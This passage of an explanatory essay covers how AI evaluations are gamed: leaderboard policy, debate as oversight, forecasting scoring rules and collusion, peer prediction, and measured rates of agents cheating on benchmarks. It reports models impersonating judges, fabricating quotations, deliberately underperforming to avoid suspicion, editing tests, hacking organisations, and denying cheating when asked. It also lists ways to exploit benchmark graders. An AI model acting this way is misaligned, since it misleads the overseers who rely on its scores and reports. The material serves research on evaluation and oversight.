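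*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rating that such copies cannot change. It treats evaluation as a three-player game. Two players each choose a model and gain the amount by which it outscores the other's. The third chooses a task and gains more when the two models' scores are further apart. The ratings are based on a joint pattern of choices in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed option. A model's rating is the amount a player would gain by switching to it from that pattern, which is always zero or less.

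Many such patterns exist, so the method picks the one that makes switching least attractive. Copying a model only duplicates an existing condition, so the ratings do not change.

On LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B tied for first place under this method. Each was strong at something different. *Deviation Ratings* addresses repeated tasks as well as repeated models, and *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that open sites like Arena need a method that handles both.

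The method needs a score for every model on every task, but Arena usually compares only two models per prompt. It also doesn't remove the lottery-ticket effect. When votes are few, two identical models get different results and no longer look like copies, so a site would also need something like You-Rank-We-Rank.

### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena has changed some of its rules since the audit, but it still allows the private testing that the audit focused on. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may test several unreleased variants as capacity allows, with no fixed limit. Arena gives them the results privately and then removes the variants. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to ban withholding scores and to limit developers to about three variants at a time.

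Since September 2025, when a developer releases a model that it had tested anonymously, the site has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Testing of a publicly available model can't be stopped once it begins, so a developer can't withdraw one that is doing badly. A developer that offers a model on Arena shortly before releasing it elsewhere must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, which addresses the problem with Llama 4. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, another of the audit's requests.

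Since September 2025, Arena has also filtered out users with statistically unusual voting patterns. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and found that these votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. It now estimates and corrects for both effects.

The site also ranks AI agents by how they behave in real sessions, and has already had to repair two of those scores. One rewarded agents for fixing mistakes after a user corrected them, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. From 30 September 2026, the score also credits agents for getting things right the first time.

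The French government's site, compar:IA, has published a similar ranking since November 2025 and updates it weekly. The ranking also uses Bradley–Terry ratings, but *compar:IA* (2026) calls the positions indicative and warns that they depend on who chooses to vote and what those voters ask.

### Debate before a judge

Some AI safety researchers want to use rivalry between AI systems to find the truth. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. These researchers hope people could use debate to supervise systems whose work they can't check unaided.

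An adviser who argues alone can hide a weak step. An opponent who wins by finding that step has an incentive to point it out, and probably can if it is equally capable. The judge then only has to decide who is right about the disputed step, rather than solve the whole problem. If false claims are harder to defend than true ones when challenged, the best way to win is to argue for the truth, and systems trained to win debates should learn to do that.

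*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early debate experiments, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates about a reading passage did not help judges. Debates helped in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could see a passage that the judge couldn't, but some of that benefit may have come simply from quoting the passage. A 2024 study found that when judges could see everything, debate had no consistent advantage over letting them answer alone.

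Carro and colleagues ran new experiments with 507 people and several AI judges. The questions covered 10 little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three short turns, and chose again. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be the wrong one.

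| Judge and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gain for people was statistically significant, but it probably overstates how well debate revealed the truth. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group began below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. A debate that only made judges unsure would have raised their accuracy towards 50%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

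For AI judges, whether debate helps seems to depend on the models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, another could agree or disagree with it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Under their main prompts, debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 to 15.7 points in three pairs, compared with hearing only the proposer. In the other two pairs it changed by 1.4 and −0.2 points, which could be chance.

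In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

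### Training with a debate opponent

A judge that is reliable at first may become less so once a model trains against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) by training a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems. Its reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged its solutions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers had the answers, so they could tell when the reward stopped tracking correctness.

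When the model trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. If the judge accepted the solution in six votes out of eight, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. It then stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't tell when to stop training.

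### The verdict is also a proxy

Debaters are rewarded for winning the judge's verdict, which can depend on things other than the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

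That estimate may be too high for debate in general. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or use tricks of its own. If both sides in a real contest used tricks equally well, the effects might cancel out, as in the two-developer game, but a more persuasive debater with the wrong answer would still have an advantage.

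Kenton and colleagues observed the same problem in training. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, which the judge tended to favour, and soon won on almost every problem. They think players trained through debate will game the judge unless developers restrict them. They kept the game balanced by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

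The critic followed its reward rather than its instructions. The researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions, but it earned more when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely admitted that a solution was correct. When they weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations. In a separate experiment, they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It improved only slowly, although similar training had taught it to recognise correct solutions itself. This is some evidence against the claim that truth is easier to defend than falsehood, at least when the judge is weak.

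Supporters of debate can reply that a judge who hears only one side is easier to fool. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. With the weakened judge, letting the solver answer the critic restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. Supporters also argue that the protection could grow as models improve, because a more capable solver faces an equally capable critic. The evidence so far comes only from mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong. A vague or political question might give the critic less to work with.

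Using several judges is another possible defence, since a trick that fools one may not fool the rest. Carro and colleagues got their best result with human judges from weighted voting. With AI judges, no group method significantly improved accuracy. When copies of one model discussed their verdicts, judges in a correct minority yielded more often than judges in a mistaken minority, even when they had been more confident. In groups of different models, judges in a mistaken minority yielded more often.

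### Rivals as watchdogs

Rivals have a reason to look for each other's gaming, which is how the audit of Arena began. Many of Singh's colleagues worked for Cohere, which had entered several models on the site. Its model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than models from larger companies. The researchers asked the operators about it in November 2024, learned that some developers were testing variants privately, and then collected data to find out how many. In their reply to the audit, the operators announced plans for the preliminary label and clearer records of retired models.

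A rival also has a motive to exaggerate, and Singh and colleagues disclosed that they had submitted models to the site. Their 100-point claim was the weakest part of their case, and the operators, who had their own reputation to protect, quickly challenged it. Both sides published figures that outsiders could compare.

In the two-developer game, an honest developer gets nothing if its rival games the score. If it could prove the gaming and the buyer disqualified the rival, it would win the contract, so with a prize of 10 it would pay up to 10 for the proof. A developer that also games the score has less to gain from exposing its rival, because it already has an even chance of winning, and it risks losing the contract if the rival exposes it in return. Rivals that all game a score in the same way may therefore keep quiet about it.

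## Scoring forecasts: the effects of prizes and of collusion

A developer can game most benchmarks alone, which makes it hard to see what rivals or partners add to the problem. Their effect is easier to see in probability forecasting, because some scoring rules give a lone forecaster no reason to report anything except an honest belief. Under these rules, a reason to misreport can arise only when there is more than one forecaster.

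The best-known of these rules is the Brier score. A forecaster who reports a probability of r for an event receives a loss of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. If they really believe that the probability is p, their expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when r = p, so reporting honestly gives the lowest expected loss. A scoring rule is proper if a lone forecaster expects to do best by reporting honestly, and strictly proper if every other report does worse in expectation.

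Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) gives the example of paying forecasters the probability they assigned to whatever happened. Someone who believes an event is 65% likely would expect 0.545 from reporting 65% and 0.65 from reporting 100%.

### When only the best forecaster wins

Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a prize goes to the one with the lower Brier loss. If both report 70%, they tie and each has a 50% chance of winning the prize. If one reports 71%, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The exaggeration adds only 0.0001 to their expected loss.

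The other forecaster can respond by going higher still, until both report 100%. Neither then gains by reporting less, because a lower report wins only if the event doesn't happen. Each again wins half the time, like the two developers who both game a test, but the scorer gets two forecasts of 100% from people who believe the probability is 70%.

Lichtendahl and Winkler, in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), found that forecasters who care about beating each other should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards zero or one. Forecasters with different beliefs have the same incentive. In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), one forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and the other reports 90%. If the first forecaster reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't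 happen, which they consider 20% likely. If they report more than 90%, they win if it does happen, which they consider 80% likely.

Real contestants do this kind of calculation. The data science site Kaggle runs an annual contest to predict American college basketball results. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of winning a prize.

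A forecasting contest can still reward dishonest forecasts when it covers many events. Organisers have often assumed otherwise, because luck matters less when there are more events. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves them wrong with a counterexample in which one forecaster knows much more than the rest. This leader does better by hedging, which means reporting less confidence than they have.

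For example, suppose a contest has 20 independent events, each with one outcome that is 90% likely. The leader knows which outcome that is, and everyone else reports 50%, for a loss of 0.25 per event. A leader who honestly reports 90% loses 0.01 when the likely outcome occurs and 0.81 when it doesn't, so to win outright they need it to occur in more than 70% of the events. If they report 70% instead, their losses are 0.09 and 0.49, and they need it to occur in more than 60%. Their chance of failing to win outright falls from about 1.1% to 0.04%.

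That is a gain of only about one percentage point, and it shrinks as events are added, so many leaders might not bother. But the distortion doesn't shrink. Monroe and colleagues show that no equilibrium in contests like this is close to honest, however many events there are. They also show, though, that two forecasters who both have a real chance of winning will report roughly what they believe if each is sufficiently uncertain about the other's quality and about the events.

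### Prizes by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honest reporting strictly best in every case. Such a rule can produce only as many results as there are forecasters, while each forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports. Some dishonest reports must therefore do as well as the honest one.

A lottery avoids this because every small change in a report can change the chance of winning. In their mechanism, ELF, forecaster i out of n wins with probability

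1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the others),

where R is 1 minus the Brier loss. It adapts a rule from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, which pays each forecaster according to how far their score exceeds the others' average. The two forecasters who believe 70% each have an expected R of 0.79 if they are honest. One who switches to 100% lowers their own to 0.70, and their chance of the prize drops from 50% to 45.5%.

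The drawback is that the most accurate forecaster often loses the lottery. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so with 100 forecasters, even a perfect one whose rivals are all completely wrong would win only 2% of the time. A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, it almost certainly picks the most accurate forecaster. But it guarantees honesty only if forecasters think that learning about one event would not change their forecasts of the others, which is doubtful for, say, several elections in one country.

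Lotteries also need more events. According to *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the number needed to find the best of n forecasters grows as n log n with a lottery, compared with log n for ordinary scoring when forecasters are honest. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) offers a compromise that adds noise to the choice of winner. The number of events it needs grows as log n, but forecasters are only approximately honest. Srinivasan and colleagues knew of no meaningful competition that had used either mechanism, and they think organisers dislike leaving a prize to chance.

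Srinivasan and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use a lottery. It scores each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' predictions, weighted to fit the results, instead of against the results themselves. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, someone who reported 6% was unlucky, so comparing them with a combined forecast of 4% is fairer than comparing them with the outcome. On real forecasting data, this method predicted forecasters' later performance better than ordinary scoring did. But Srinivasan and colleagues have not proved that it makes honesty the best strategy, and a large group of forecasters who moved their reports together might be able to shift the standard for everyone.

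### When forecasters collude

A scorer can avoid the distortion from prizes by paying every forecaster their own Brier score. Each then does best by being honest, but only if they act separately. Suppose two forecasters believe 40% and 80%, and agree that both will report 60%. Their combined losses are:

| Reports | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 | 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 |
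| 60% and 60% | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

They save 0.08 whatever happens. To see why, let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let k forecasters have beliefs pᵢ with mean m. Then

Σ(x − pᵢ)² = k(x − m)² + Σ(pᵢ − m)².

The left side is their combined loss if they are honest, and the first term on the right is their combined loss if they all report the mean. The second term, the sum of squared distances from the mean, is the amount they save by reporting the mean. This term doesn't contain x, so the saving is certain, and it grows with the square of the disagreement.

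One of the two forecasters can still get a worse score individually. If the event happens, the one who believed 80% has a loss of 0.16 instead of 0.04, so the other must compensate them. If the two share a team score, no payment is necessary.

Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, call this kind of certain profit "arbitrage". They prove that every strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event allows it whenever the colluders disagree. Under such a rule, an honest forecaster's expected reward is a convex curve when plotted against their belief, and the expected reward for any fixed report is the line tangent to the curve at that report. The average of the colluders' tangent lines lies below the curve. Some other tangent line has the same slope as this average and lies above it everywhere, so if the colluders all make the report where that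 line touches the curve, they earn more in total whether or not the event happens.

Scoring forecasters against each other doesn't prevent collusion. Chun and Shachter show that colluders still profit under rules that pay each forecaster relative to the group, as long as someone outside the coalition is there to take the loss. ELF has the same weakness. If the forecasters who believe 40% and 80% are two of four contestants, both reporting 60% raises their combined chance of the prize by 1.3 percentage points.

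Forecasters may collude without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a website that collects forecasts, submits the average under each person's name, pays everyone what their own forecast would have earned, and keeps the difference. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues add in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (2020) that organisers often have forecasters discuss a question in small groups before answering, which improves accuracy but also gives them a chance to collude.

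When forecasters collude, the scorer pays more for less information. Two reports of 60% look like agreement, so the scorer may trust them too much and not seek other opinions. The scorer also can't tell which forecaster is more accurate, or give that one more weight. A scorer who trusted the second forecaster three times as much as the first would have combined 40% and 80% into 70%, but now gets 60%. Chun and Shachter note that a scorer who wanted only the plain average loses no information if the colluders report that average. But the colluders might report something else, because any shared report between about 55.3% and 63.2% also guarantees them a profit.

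### Rules that remove the certain profit

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper rule could prevent arbitrage. Freeman and colleagues found one that does, provided all reports stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. But its payments are impractically large, and could run into the trillions of dollars for five forecasters who report between 10% and 90%. Scaling the payments down preserves the incentive to report honestly in theory, but forecasters whose average report is near 50% would then earn almost the same whatever they report.

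Freeman and colleagues also considered giving up strict honesty. A scorer could pay $1 to each forecaster who put more than 50% on what happened, and nothing to the others. This rule is proper and prevents arbitrage, but someone who believes 80% loses nothing by reporting 51%. Freeman and colleagues improved on this rule by adding a payment based on the median report's score. Honesty is then the only strategy that no other strategy can match or beat in every situation, although in many situations a forecaster still loses nothing by reporting falsely.

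Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, solved the original problem. With m forecasters, each receives

s(own report) − (m − 1)² × s(average report of the others) + α × q,

where s is 1 minus twice the Brier loss for a yes-or-no event, and q is the average probability that the others gave to what happened. The constant α must be either negative or at least 2(m − 1)² times the number of possible outcomes. For three forecasters and a yes-or-no event, that means below 0 or at least 16.

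The rule is strictly proper because only the first term depends on a forecaster's own report. The second term makes a coalition's total reward depend only on its average report. Suppose a third forecaster reports 50% while the first two move from 40% and 80% to 60% each. Their own scores rise by 0.16 in total, but the amounts subtracted from those scores rise by the same total, so they gain nothing. Because of the α term, changing their average lowers their total reward under at least one outcome.

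Colluders can still gain on average if they accept some risk. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that if all the forecasters believe 50%, they can expect to earn more by all reporting 100%. With three forecasters, the expected gain is 1.5 points each. The rule subtracts four times the score of the others' average, so the group profits by making that average inaccurate. This could leave the scorer worse off than ordinary arbitrage would, since the reports no longer resemble anyone's belief. But each member could gain another half point by breaking the agreement and reporting 50%, so the group needs some way to enforce it.

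Neyman and Roughgarden asked whether any strictly proper rule prevents expected gains from collusion too. Edwards presents random pairing as the answer, with each forecaster paid the difference between their score and their partner's. This makes collusion less profitable but doesn't remove the incentive. Two colluders paired together can't gain, because their rewards always add up to zero. But if each is paired with an outsider, averaging 40% and 80% is as profitable as before, because the outsiders' scores don't depend on the colluders' reports. With four forecasters, that happens two times out of three.

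### When nobody knows the right answer

All these rules need an outcome to score against, but many questions never get one, or get it too late. Peer prediction instead scores each answer by comparing it with other parties' answers. The simplest version rewards agreement, and it fails badly. Suppose two AI judges independently decide whether legal arguments are sound, each is right 80% of the time, and half the arguments are sound. If both are honest, they agree on 68% of the cases. If both always answer "yes", they always agree. Neither can gain by becoming honest alone, so always answering "yes" is an equilibrium, and it scores higher than honesty.

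*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls a strategy uninformative if the agent's answers, whether constant or random, don't depend on what it observed. One defence is to give both judges many cases and score them by how often their answers match on the same case, minus how often they match on different cases. Honest judges match 68% of the time on the same case and half the time on different cases, so they score 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. Judges who always say "yes" always match, on the same case or different ones, so they score zero.

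This removes constant answers but not every kind of empty agreement. The judges could say "yes" whenever an argument is longer than typical. They would then always agree on the same case and agree half the time on different cases, scoring 0.5. Length doesn't show whether an argument is sound, but judges can agree on it more easily than on soundness. Comparing their answers only with each other can't reveal which shared feature they are using.

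### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer was read earns the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If its answer raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.4, it earns log 2, or about 0.69. An answer that the expert already expected from everybody earns nothing, which protects against uninformative agreement.

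They prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any participant more, provided that participants and experts share the same prior beliefs. With a large and varied enough pool, honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when those beliefs differ. But the model only lets participants report or distort their own answers, so it doesn't cover agreements based on something else, such as length. The expert's predictions must also account for how participants will answer. If everyone answers "0" and a fixed expert doesn't account for this, seeing one such answer might raise the probability it gives to "0", which would reward the participant who gave that answer.

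In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues taught a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, without using any correct answers. The model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

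They also measured how well each kind of score correlated with whether an answer was correct:

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Ordinary AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction worked best with small experts, and the scores from the largest expert favoured wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it is shown, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and scores lower. This would make the method useful for supervising models stronger than any trusted judge. But someone has to choose the expert, and Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidates on questions with known answers. The results also varied by subject, and the correlation between average score and accuracy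 across categories of questions was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The method is also less secure against groups of deceptive models. Among four participants judged by a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but deceptive models scored better once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest models mostly still scored higher. The deceptive models were following prompts and had not been trained together to raise their scores, so this was an easier test than deliberate collusion. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems don't cover collusion.

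*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses peer scores one step earlier. Several models judge another model's answers and earn rewards based on each other's judgements, while the answering model learns to satisfy the majority of the judges. If the judges settled on a shared mistake, the answering model would learn it too.

### Training on a majority vote

Developers also use a cruder form of peer scoring, in which a model answers the same question many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. The peers are copies of the same model, and nothing penalises uninformative agreement. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward pushes a model towards whichever answer it already gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time, training would push it towards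 always giving that wrong answer.

The copies can also agree on an answer that has nothing to do with the question. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model trained on 64 ten-option questions mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. A large enough bonus for exploration prevented this collapse, although keeping the answers varied doesn't make them correct. With a majority-vote reward, every run collapsed when the bonus was 20% below the predicted threshold, and none did when it was about 20% above. In some cases, a bonus that could prevent a collapse was too small to reverse one.

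Majority voting can still be useful. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models with strong earlier training in a subject improved under rewards of this kind, while others quickly reached a high reward without learning much that carried over to new problems. For one small Llama model, further training on mathematics and on worked reasoning fixed this. But *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp drops in performance for all three Qwen models it trained on mathematics problems with majority voting. As of October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* still described the question of when such training works as unsettled. It examines whether the errors in the votes have something in common across a batch of questions. Giving the same letter for every question is an error of that kind, since training then rewards the same mistake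 throughout the batch.

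## How often AI agents game the tests they take

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how a score fails when a language model trains against it. The three OpenAI researchers expected to see no adversarial Goodhart. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices on 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against a smaller reward model and tracked the larger one's score.

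The larger model's score rose at first and then fell. When they generated n answers and kept the one that the smaller model rated highest, the larger model's score followed the formula

R = d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, R peaks at d = 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and returns to zero at d = 5. They settled on the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

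Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal failure. They discounted adversarial failure because their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy, but warned that stronger models might be, and that their formulas could then break down. Their own results gave no evidence of this, since a model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion.

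Stronger models have since gamed their tests. In the closest later experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, a model learned to impersonate its judge. Training can reinforce a trick like that without the model planning anything, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports many cases from 2026 that appear deliberate, with exploits that take more steps than before. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites one from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

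In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents also gamed a test together. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic saw models hack into real organisations during safety tests. These incidents show that agents game tests, but not how often they do it.

### Benchmarks that can be gamed

A benchmark may be easy to game even if no model has gamed it. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight benchmarks for AI agents. Their program looked for ways to get a high score without doing any of the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the program scored 100%, or very nearly, on six of the benchmarks. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistance, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer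 use.

The team's paper followed in May. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine. They found 219 separate flaws, of eight kinds:

- The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change what the grader relies on.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The grader runs code, or processes data, that the agent controls.
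- An AI judge reads the agent's output, which may contain instructions aimed at the judge.
- The grader looks for certain words and doesn't check whether the answer is right.
- The grading rule has a gap, so an easier result than the intended one earns full marks.
- The grader trusts results that the agent could have altered.
- The agent has permissions that the task doesn't require.

Some of these flaws are harmless alone. Unneeded internet access, for instance, matters only if agents can find something useful online. Flaws become more serious in combination, and many of the benchmarks had several. SWE-bench, which measures whether agents can fix real bugs in published software, relied on test results from an environment that the agent's submission could modify.

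The auditing program had to enter each benchmark through its official route, and its exploits could use only information and actions available to a model taking the test, so a model could use the same exploits. But the program had also studied the grading code in advance, and its only job was to find flaws. Its scores show what a model could get if it set out to cheat. An ordinary model that tries to do the tasks may never encounter the flaws.

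According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Poolside found that all four of the agent benchmarks it used could be gamed, because solutions were available online or in a project's stored history. Poolside removed the leaked history, ran its models, then checked the runs with an AI judge and by hand, and found no significant gaming. Wang and colleagues report that another coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, copied about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers from project histories. Its developers had claimed a score of 81.4%, which would have been about 61% if the model couldn't have solved any of those problems without copying.

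### How often models game them

In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, looked for cheating in logs of model runs that it had collected for other purposes. An AI tool searched the logs, and people checked every successful run it flagged. Hamin and Edelman divide the cases into solution contamination, in which the model finds information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, in which it exploits a fault in the scoring.

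Successful cheating was rare. CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of SWE-bench. It found two runs in which OpenAI's o3 looked up a newer version of the code, and five in which o4-mini wrote code to suit the tests. That is 7 out of 2,490 runs, or about 0.3%. The rate was also 0.3% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string of text called a flag. It was 4.8% on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where agents are supposed to attack a server through a particular known weakness, but several models produced the required effect by other means, such as overwhelming the server with data.

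In *Every Model Cheats* (July 2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode reported far higher rates of cheating on Cybench. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty challenges under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the mildest instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, and only one model never cheated. Models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. For some models, the overall pass rate was as much as five times the rate without cheating.

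The honest rate probably understates a model's ability a little, because it counts every challenge on which the model looked up the answer as unsolved, and the model might have solved some of those unaided.

Stricter instructions reduced cheating. One version told the models to solve each challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or the solution. The strictest added that evaluators were monitoring the run, listed the prohibited actions, and threatened automatic failure for any of them. Under the strictest version, the share of runs with any cheating, successful or not, fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more when warned. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

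In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from 475 runs on hacking tasks for each of five OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models attempted to cheat in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4), according to a Chinese news report, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026). Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) adds that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked.

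### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the gap comes from dividing by different totals. Each of Kouremetis's three conditions had 22 × 23 = 506 runs. The percentages for the mildest condition imply 210 passes, 78 of which involved cheating, and another 89 runs in which a model cheated but still failed. The 78 cheated passes are 37.1% of passes but only 15.4% of runs, and the share of runs is the figure to compare with CAISI's.

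| Source and test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, SWE-bench Verified | Runs passed by cheating | 0.3% |
| CAISI, Cybench | Runs passed by cheating | 0.3% |
| CAISI, CVE-Bench | Runs passed by cheating | 4.8% |
| Kouremetis, mildest instructions | Runs passed by cheating | 15.4% |
| Kouremetis, mildest instructions | Runs with any cheating | 33.0% |
| Kouremetis, strictest instructions | Runs with any cheating | 8.5% |
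| UK AI Security Institute, five models | Runs with any cheating | 7.8% to 14.1% |

That still leaves a fiftyfold difference between 15.4% and 0.3% on the same benchmark. Differences between the models explain some of it. CAISI's logs included much older models, and only o3 and GPT-5 had found flags online. Kouremetis also gave agents dedicated tools for searching and reading the web, whereas CAISI's agents had to access the web through general programming tools.

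The definition of cheating matters at least as much. Under the mildest instructions, Kouremetis let the models use every tool they had, including web search, and didn't tell them to avoid published solutions, but still counted looking one up as cheating. That is reasonable for measuring how many challenges the models really solved, because looking up a flag is no evidence of hacking skill. But the 33.0% rate overstates how readily models break rules, and the 8.5% rate under an explicit ban is more informative.

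CAISI's figures could also have been much higher if they had included failed attempts to cheat. All 14 models whose guesses it charted had tried to guess a Cybench flag without solving the challenge, some on most of their attempts. No guess worked, so none counts towards the 0.3%. Other agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the grader restores the original tests before marking.

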